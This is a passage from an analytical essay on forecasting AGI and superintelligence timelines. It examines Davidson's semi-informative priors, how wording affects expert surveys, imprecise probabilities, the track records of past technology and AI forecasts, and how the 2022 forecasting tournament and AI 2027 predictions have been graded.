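In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to give such a number an explicit basis. A prior is the probability someone assigns before considering a particular body of evidence. Davidson asked what a person should believe about AGI if they knew how much work researchers had done since the field began in 1956 and that the work had not yet succeeded, but not how close it was to succeeding. Davidson's AGI can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Superintelligence requires greater ability, so the results are probably too high for claim B.

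The method adapts Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for sunrises, which gives the next sunrise a probability of $(N+1)/(N+2)$ after $N$ sunrises in a row. Applied to AGI, with each year as an attempt, the rule gives a $1/(T+2)$ chance of success in the year after $T$ failures. For the first year that is 50%, which is far too high. Davidson therefore set the first-year chance to $1/m$, with $m$ much larger than 2. After $T$ failures, the chance of success in the following year is then $1/(m+T)$.

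To find the chance of success within $n$ years, we multiply the chances of failing in each of them. Most terms cancel:

$$\frac{m+T-1}{m+T}\cdot\frac{m+T}{m+T+1}\cdots\frac{m+T+n-2}{m+T+n-1}=\frac{m+T-1}{m+T+n-1}.$$

Subtracting this from 1 gives

$$P=\frac{n}{m-1+T+n}.$$

If we count each year from 1957 to 2026 as a failure, $T$ is 70. The value of $n$ is 74 for 2027 through 2100 and 9 for 2027 through 2035.

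| Chance of success in the first year | AGI by the end of 2035 | AGI by the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 11% | 51% |
| 1/100 | 5% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 2% | 17% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 6% |

The choice of $m$ therefore determines most of the answer. A first-year chance of $1/m$ implies about even odds of success within the first $m$ years, so someone who chooses 1,000 judges that, as of 1956, AGI had about even odds of arriving within a thousand years. Davidson chose $m$ using reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transform work and society. These gave a range from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as the central value. Davidson calls these judgments highly subjective.

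When $m$ is 300, seventy years of failure lower the probability of AGI only slightly, because someone who expects a project to take centuries learns little from its first few decades. At the start, the chance of AGI within 74 years would have been 20%. After those 70 years, the chance for the next 74 years is still 17%.

The definition of an attempt makes a larger difference. Davidson also tried counting each percentage increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems, as an attempt. Both were growing fast, so the coming years would contain many more attempts than if each year counted as one. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research effort and 15% with computing power. Davidson's weighted average was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

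A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which explains Davidson's method, objected that a "first trial" of AGI is too unclear an event to have a probability. Davidson argues that the trials need not be real, because they are a convenient way to spread belief over the total effort AGI might require, and another way of spreading it would give similar results if the inputs reflected the same expectations.

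A more serious limitation is that the method ignores observed progress. The formula would give the same figures in 2026 even if the best AI could play only checkers. Davidson intended the result as a starting point, which can be updated with Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader thinks the past decade's progress was ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by the end of 2035 as if it will not. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of arrival by ten, which raises the probability from 5% to 35% for $m = 100$, from 2% to 20% for $m = 300$, and from 1% to 8% for $m = 1{,}000$. The reader has to judge the factor of ten without help from the reference class.

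Forecasters who start from a base rate and adjust it only slightly have done badly on AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best forecasters, human and machine, have underestimated AI progress every year. This may be a run of correlated errors, or AI may be a field where reasoning from a big idea, such as scaling laws, works better than counting past cases. Either way, the errors were underestimates, not the exaggeration that Narayanan and Kapoor suspected in forecasts of extinction.

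### Surveys and their wording

Averaging many experts' judgments helps only if their errors differ, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median dates for two similar milestones were 69 years apart. Researchers also tended to give earlier dates when asked for the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached than when given a year and asked for the chance.

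Researchers gave a median probability of 5% that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median was 10% for the same outcome caused by *human inability to control* advanced AI, although the narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so each person may have been consistent, but a politician could have quoted either median as what AI researchers believe.

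The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that can correct some of these weaknesses by questioning the same people repeatedly and scoring their forecasts later. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which had 339 experts. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the forecasts. Narayanan co-authored the paper, which fits his view that people can usefully forecast milestones.

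The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May 2026 of when AGI will exist. Here AGI means a commercially available system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039. That date is four years after claim B's deadline, and the forecast is for a less capable machine than the one in claim B. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

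The panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos, so the median forecast left little room for growth in the remaining seven months. Many forecasts of claim B rely on the trend in these time horizons.

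Small changes in a question's wording can also change the probability people give. The panel's first report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows how much the answers to these two questions can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and sees a 90% chance that the panel will call progress rapid if it is and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

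The institute corrected the text. At least one superforecaster admitted having misread the question, so nobody knows which reading of it the 23% reflects. A commenter also pointed out that even the "slow" scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, which may have nudged people toward expecting fast progress.

The institute chose this odd design because people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, but anyone can count the panel's votes. The AGI question has the same design and the same drawback, because each answer combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. titotal suggests asking for the two beliefs separately, which would allow scoring without hiding what the experts think.

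### The same evidence and different numbers

In November 2026, well-informed people with much the same evidence still gave very different forecasts. Dwarkesh Patel had earlier expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. This is a lower bar than the superintelligence in claim B, which must be *much* better than those experts.

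Patel changed position mainly because of mathematics, where AI went from failing at school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI still shows very little ability to ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs this ability less than mathematics does, because companies want methods that work and will accept them without a theory of why they work. The comparison with mathematics supports an expectation of fast progress on well-defined research problems. It gives less support to the further claim about experts in *every* field, because many fields have no quick way to check an answer.

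Two weeks later Patel hosted a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce extreme superintelligence within about three years, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They disagreed mostly about whether AI researchers working with a fixed supply of chips and data could improve AI many times over before the gains ran out. Erdil thought the evidence for this was too weak to justify high confidence.

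Fisher and Severini trace most such disputes to different philosophies of history and quote Hinton's remark that he worries about extinction because he is "mildly depressed". Temperament may also play a part here. But Erdil and Kokotajlo named a quantity that researchers can measure better, so new evidence could narrow their disagreement.

Their disagreement also doesn't affect every decision. Both thought the danger large enough that society needs a serious plan. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 5%, it is worth taking at both 15% and 50%. The disagreement matters for a step with serious downsides, such as a long pause, that makes sense only above 30%.

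### Ranges, possibilities and Knightian uncertainty

Someone who finds a single number dishonest can give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. A person whose range for claim B is 5 to 40% would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if B comes true, sell one for 40 cents or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. Nobody can force a certain loss on that person, so Ramsey's argument does not require a single number.

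The drawback of a range is that it sometimes doesn't settle a decision. The $10 billion of preparations is worth buying if the probability is above 10%, but the range extends both above and below that threshold. A government would need another rule, such as planning for the highest probability it takes seriously, and people will disagree about which rule to use. If the same preparations cost $1 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and they would be worth buying at every probability in the range.

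Ranges are also hard to score, because a forecaster can avoid being wrong by making them wider. In the extreme case, a person who treats every probability between 0 and 100% as equally acceptable can never learn, because evidence moves each number in the range but the range still runs from 0 to 100%.

A forecaster can instead say only that superintelligence *may* exist by 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer plain statements of concern to falsely precise numbers, partly because people interpret the numbers so differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%, which bewildered experts. Saying "may" avoids that confusion and is enough to justify preparing a scenario. But it covers a chance of 0.01% as well as 40%, so it can't help anyone decide how much to spend, and no outcome would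 show it was wrong.

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for cases where people can measure the chances, as with dice or fire insurance, and "uncertainty" for cases where they cannot, as when a business owner launches a new kind of product. On this view, claim B is a case of uncertainty, and a figure such as 35% misleads people by suggesting that they can measure its chances.

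Knight's distinction is a useful warning against treating a guess like an insurer's table. But people who accept it can no longer compare options by their average results and need a different rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. That rule depends on which outcomes someone thought to list, and it gives an unlikely disaster the same weight as a likely one. The distinction is also less sharp than Knight made it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree. Claim B lies between fire insurance and an alien landing, since researchers can measure some of the trends behind it.

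For claim B, a forecaster does best to publish a range, the reasons for both ends, and one number within the range that others can score in 2036. It also helps to say what would change that number. One surprising result might reasonably double a 30% estimate that rests on a guess about AI research, but it should barely move one based on a thousand similar cases.

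## Check the record of old long-range forecasts

Nobody can score a forecast of claim B before 2036. But many long-range forecasts from past decades have passed their target dates, so we can check how they turned out. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this question in 2019 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found that most arguments about it relied on anecdotes about famous successes or failures. He then looked for systematic evidence, but concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from it.

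### How to score an old forecast

One of his examples is a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Anyone can check that it was wrong, because instruments on Mauna Loa in Hawaii measured about 370 that year.

The forecast was also rather good, and scoring it only as "wrong" would leave out how close it came. The level in 1972 was about 327 parts per million and had risen by about 0.9 a year over the previous decade. A forecast of no change would have missed the 2000 level by 42, and extending the trend in a straight line would have missed it by 17. The forecast missed by 10, and the level reached 380 around 2005.

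A 1964 forecast said that automation would advance by 2000 from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count as "high-IQ" if it did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. The forecast came true if chess counts, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it failed under most other interpretations.

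Vagueness is the first of seven obstacles that Muehlhauser lists. The other six are:

- The facts may be unavailable. To check a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, scorers found figures for other years but not for 2000.
- Forecasters rarely say how confident they are. Being right half the time is good for someone who claimed 50% and terrible for someone who claimed 90%.
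- Scorers usually have no baseline, so they can't tell a hard forecast from an easy one.
- Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. Even for the most famous studies, Muehlhauser found no sign that the original teams or their funders ever checked the results.
- When one method does better than another, researchers can seldom tell why, because nobody ran a randomized trial.
- Old forecasts may differ in subject and method from the one a reader has to judge.

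### Collections of technology forecasts

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (most accurate) to 5 (least accurate). About 45% of the forecasts passed, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower.

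Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener were in their forecasts. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also separately listed "less likely" innovations, with odds that work out to between 17 and 83%, which suggests that they gave each of the 100 innovations on their main list a probability above 83%.

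If Kahn and Wiener gave every item a 90% probability, their average Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers a milder reading, in which they meant something between 65% and 90%. Even at 65%, their score would be 0.29, so they were overconfident on any plausible reading. It is harder to tell whether they were bad at spotting future technology, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same list.

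The accuracy of old long-range forecasts varied widely by field. Albright's judges marked about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct. "Pervasive business use of computers" was among the best rated, while human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but could not explain why from its data.

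Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti found a similar pattern in 2018, when they scored forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Forecasts about gathering and processing information did better than forecasts about physical effects, such as those of new weapons. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), puts the overall accuracy of the forecasts in this study at 76% and of those in another at 37%. He adds that such figures are hard to interpret without a sense of how difficult the forecasts were.

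This pattern is mildly encouraging for claim B and discouraging for claim A, which depends on heavy engineering. But many of the successful computing forecasts predicted that machines would keep getting cheaper, faster and more common. Forecasts of machines with general intelligence had a very different record.

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only its method and its time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or had shorter horizons. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, so a reader can't correct a forecast by adding a few years.

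They also concluded, more harshly, that long-term forecasts had "a worse success rate than a random guess", a phrase the philosopher Christian Tarsney quotes in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. Muehlhauser does not find their model of random guessing convincing. In some tournaments, forecasters choose among fixed answers, such as whether a country's borders will expand, shrink or stay the same, and a random guess is right one time in three, but most old technology forecasts had no such list of answers.

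Suppose someone in 1970 predicted when an invention would arrive, and scorers count the prediction as correct if it falls within five years of the real date. A guesser who picks a date at random from the next 30 years has about a one in three chance of being right, if the invention arrives in the middle of that period. The chance drops to about one in ten for a guesser who picks from the next 100 years. The same forecasters could therefore look better or worse than random, depending on which guesser researchers compare them with.

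Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up from Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, who registered the study's design in advance and published the raw data in 2018. The study treated every forecast as a claim that an event would first happen around a certain year. That method does not suit a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would *not* become a significant share of farms by 2000, since it predicts no event that could come early or late. Muehlhauser advised against drawing major conclusions from the study, but thought others might find a better way to score its forecasts.

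### "Fine" or very poor

For a simpler test, Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and ignored the fiction. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead, and its last two columns regroup Karnofsky's counts.

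| | All clear cases | What technology can do | Its effects on the economy or culture | All, with unclear cases and near misses counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 32% of 37 | 35% of 66 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 40% of 110 | 40% of 325 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 19% of 26 | 28% of 67 |

Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars by 2014 and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. Asimov also wrongly expected cars to hover. Karnofsky thought the three writers' combined record was mediocre but not hopeless. They gave no probabilities and few reasons, so he expects today's forecasts of transformative AI, which rest on far more work, to be more accurate. He would take those forecasts seriously even if, like Asimov's, they were right on only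 about 50% of hard questions.

The programmer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in the same year. Luu took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and judged their predictions strictly. Many were too vague to score. Among the futurists Luu could score, Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Kurzweil's admirers had given him 86% on the same list of predictions.

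Luu also criticized Arb's scoring. Arb gave credit for a statement that people "may well" use computers fully to foster creativity, which no outcome could contradict. It also counted a string of questions about computers in professional sports as a correct prediction. Luu would count near misses as misses, whereas Karnofsky left them out. Counting near misses as misses still leaves the science-fiction writers well ahead of Luu's futurists, as the last column of the table shows. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of people and from how strictly each scorer read their predictions.

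Luu and Karnofsky disagree even when they use the same ratings of Kurzweil's predictions. Readers of the forum LessWrong had rated 105 predictions he made in 1999 about 2019. Karnofsky used pooled totals, in which ratings of "false" or "weakly false" outnumbered "true" or "weakly true" by almost three to one. Luu averaged the ratings of each prediction and found that only three predictions came out as true. Luu's method is better, because raters could skip predictions, so pooling gives more weight to the ones that more people rated.

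Luu's strictness suits claim B because the date is part of the claim. A reader who only wants to know whether a technology will ever arrive can learn more from Karnofsky's approach, which gives credit for getting the direction right. All three writers were better at predicting what technology could do than what effects it would have. A forum post, *Futurism's Track Record*, reports the same impression from a wide reading of old predictions, finding that futurists were fairly good at judging what was feasible, too optimistic about dates, and poor at foreseeing social consequences.

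Luu also looked for people who had predicted well, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, and Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s. They knew their subjects in detail and studied their own mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. Luu picked the successful forecasters from memory, and may have remembered them because they were lucky. Still, a reader can easily check whether a forecaster has published a list of misses.

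### A 25-year test

Muehlhauser points out that expert accuracy in Tetlock's early research fell toward chance at about five years ahead but didn't reach it, and that very few of the forecasts Tetlock had scored by then looked as far as ten years ahead. The research is still often cited as proof that experts can't see more than five years ahead.

The deadlines for the longer forecasts have since passed. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions secede. The researchers compared specialists in each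 topic with well-educated generalists, and both with two baselines: one that always predicts no change, and one that always uses the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Brier scores (lower is better) | No change | True frequency | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
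| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. In 25-year forecasts of nuclear proliferation, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for generalists. Specialists were no better than generalists at forecasting border changes, and as forecasts looked further ahead, both groups' errors grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear proliferation.

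In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues used another measure, roughly how often forecasters give a higher probability to a change that happens than to one that doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. For specialists on nuclear weapons, the figure fell only from 98% at five years to 97% at 25. On borders, it fell from 86% to 75%.

They accept the political scientist Daniel Treisman's explanation that specialists gain an advantage when there are regularities that outsiders can't easily see. A country needs certain known technologies and motives to build a bomb, whereas borders change for many different reasons.

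In 1997 everyone knew that a nuclear bomb was possible, and several governments knew exactly how to make one. We know some of what superintelligence would require, such as chips and money, but nobody has a tested list of what would be sufficient. Forecasting it is more like forecasting the first atomic bomb before the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938. Good forecasts of which country would get the bomb next therefore tell us little about how well anyone can forecast claim B.

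Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. The samples were small, with only four specialists in 1988, and people classified themselves as experts. Forecasters spent only about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of all answers were zero. The researchers had also chosen slow-moving topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, and the period turned out to be fairly calm.

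These scores also reflect only the one course that history took. In 1997 the specialists gave an average chance of 11% that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within 25 years, and the generalists gave 18%. None were used, so the specialists scored better, but the generalists would have scored better if one had been. Someone who gives claim B a very low probability can likewise build up a good record until the event happens.

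Readers can also use the study to check a new forecast without waiting for its outcome. If an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their estimates too little for longer periods. The nuclear specialists' estimates came closest to the formula. A forecaster may have reasons to expect the risk to change over time, but should be able to state them.

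### Old dates for human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong, who calculated the launches to other galaxies, has also studied predictions of AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, reducing each to a single year. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%).

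A common explanation for this clustering is that twenty years is near enough to make a predictor's work seem important but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy, so the evidence doesn't support it.

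They argue that we should expect experts to be bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Experts become accurate through quick feedback on repeated tasks, and people who make these predictions get none. The wide disagreement among experts supports this argument, because if their predicted dates are fifty years apart, many of those dates must be badly wrong no matter when human-level AI arrives.

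Their other evidence is weaker. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these clustered in the same way as the rest, so Armstrong and Sotala suspected that newer predictions shared the same faults. But until human-level AI exists, every prediction whose date has passed must have failed, whether AI is about to arrive or still centuries away. The failures do show that confident experts have been wrong, and by how much.

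The best-known early forecasts came from leaders of the field. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

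| Prediction | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing (1950): a machine passes as human in 30% of short conversations | About 2000 | Failed |
| Simon (1965): machines can do any human work | 1985 | Failed |
| Minsky (1967): AI substantially solved | Within a generation, or by about 1997 | Failed |
| Vinge (1993): intelligence greater than human | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
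| Kurzweil (1999): a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open |

Vinge's thirty-year deadline has passed, but in the same essay he gave the wider range in the table and said he would be surprised by a date outside it. Kurzweil's prediction is about a conversation test, not superintelligence, so it could come true even if claim B is false. Whether Kurzweil's prediction comes true also depends on how hard the test is. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 on the 2029 date. The rules of the bet require long interviews, which are much harder to pass than the five-minute conversations Turing described.

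If superintelligence arrives by 2030, Vinge would deserve some credit, but the 95 dated predictions were spread over many decades, so somebody was likely to be close whatever happened. An accurate prediction is more impressive if the forecaster's reasons also turn out to be right.

Armstrong and Sotala suggest checking whether the reasons given for a forecast involve "grind", which is work that mostly needs time and money, or "insight", which is new ideas like the wheel in MacIntyre's story. Insight is much harder to predict. Their example of it in 2012 was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The conjecture dates from 1859, and they took its age as a hint that a proof was probably not close. A forecaster who relies on grind must first show that grind is enough, so they don't conclude that such forecasts are always better. Many forecasters skipped this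 step and went straight from the growth of computing power to a date for AI.

### Beyond a century

All the studies so far cover horizons of decades. Tarsney knows of nothing like a dataset of forecasts for more than a century ahead, and calls the forecasts in Muehlhauser's review medium-term. Anyone predicting how a civilization will behave over millions of years, on its way to other galaxies, therefore has no track record to cite.

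David Rhys Bernard and Eva Vivalt discuss the problem in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Hilary Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, a reader's essay about the chapter, Bernard and Vivalt conclude that forecasts decades or centuries ahead face serious difficulties, including incomplete data and nonlinear dynamics, in which small causes can have large effects. These difficulties are good reasons to expect large errors, but we can't tell from them how large the errors will be.

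Tetlock and colleagues tried to estimate accuracy at longer horizons by fitting a curve to their results at 5, 10 and 25 years and extending it to 100. On this projection, the specialists on nuclear weapons would still easily beat someone who always answers 50% at the 100-year horizon, while forecasts about borders would be no better than that after about fifty years. The projection rests on only three horizons. Always answering 50% is also an easy standard to beat, because when most countries don't change, predicting "no change" scores far better.

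Better evidence will come slowly. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within 50 and 100 years, forecasts that can be checked in 2047 and 2097. For the full century, specialists gave an average of 40% and generalists 42%, so even the outcome in 2097 won't help much in deciding which group to trust.

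## Grade the recent forecasts of AI progress

Some forecasts of AI progress from the 2020s can already be checked. The largest collection comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. During the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war gave probabilities on 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers.

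### The 2022 tournament

Both groups underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they gave these average probabilities to the results that AI systems went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
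| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that an answer of 50% would have scored.

One question proves little, however. If 38 independent events each have a 2.3% chance, there is a 59% chance that at least one will happen, and people will talk about that one afterwards. The Olympiad result also does little to separate the two groups. Their scores on it differ by 0.12, which changes an average over 38 questions by only 0.003.

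Four misses in the same direction are better evidence than one. If the four results were independent, their combined probability would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same improvement in language models raised all four scores, so this was closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. A reader therefore can't correct such forecasts by assuming that people always underestimate technology.

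Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. As individuals, though, neither group beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat extending the trend either. The institute notes that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors simple rules. Even so, anyone whose forecast for 2035 departs from the trend needs a reason from outside these results to think they can beat it.

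The institute also compared forecasters' short-range accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The accuracy scores therefore don't help anyone choose between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% for human extinction from AI.

This result is better evidence against a strong link than against a weak one, because with only 38 questions, luck affects everyone's score. If luck accounted for half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.14, which could easily go undetected in a study of 169 people.

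### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

A detailed scenario like *AI 2027* is harder to score than a list of questions, because nobody expects all of it to happen. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Lifland recalled putting the chance that AIs would end up with the particular goals described in the scenario at perhaps 10 or 20%. If a story has ten independent details that are each 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%.

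The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how fast AI is progressing compared with the scenario. If a quantity takes six months to reach a given level in the scenario and eight months in reality, its pace is 75%. In February 2026 the project put the overall pace at about 65%.

That figure depends on how the project averaged its 15 quantitative predictions. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The project preferred to average by category because it considers how much computing power companies will have less uncertain than what AI will be able to do with it. This is sensible, but forecasters should choose the averaging method before they see the results.

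The choice between 0.65 and 0.84 affects the dates. In the scenario, the intelligence explosion takes place during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029, while dividing by 0.84 gives mid-2027 to mid-2028. The project's own estimate, which allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

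The individual grades varied widely:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon on METR's tasks | 104% or 66% of the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI software research | 17% of the predicted pace |

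The time horizon forecast gets two grades because the project published a graph with an error. Growth in the time horizon matched a typical run of the underlying model but fell well short of the line on the graph, so someone could praise or attack the forecast by choosing which comparison to cite.

An article in the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the research speed-up got the worst grade even though it matters most, since it drives the whole plot. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had mainly misjudged the starting point. Suppose, for example, that forecasters think AI already makes research 20% faster and predict 40% a year later. They then learn that the true figures were 5% and 23%. The speed-up grew by 18 points, close to the 20 they predicted, but measured from their original estimate of 20%, it grew by only 3.

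Their explanation is plausible, and the predicted growth rate still holds under it. It also means that in April 2025 they didn't know how much AI was helping researchers. A randomized trial by METR later found that programmers working on open-source software took longer when allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90%, with a rough central figure of 75%. Part of the change may come from which predictions it graded. The project dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and its computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had been on schedule. Its largest remaining error was about how prominent AI would be to the public. The project wondered whether it should have chosen a better survey question, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. It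 may be right, but people who grade their own predictions are more likely to question a measure when they score badly on it.

Other predictions had no number attached, so the forecasters graded them by their own reading of events. They judged most of the 2025 predictions to be on pace. For instance, companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants and few people used them, as predicted. The forecasters admitted that some predictions had been easy because they were already true when the scenario came out. They also recorded misses. The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, compared with three to nine months in the scenario, and by August 2026 China's government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario predicted.

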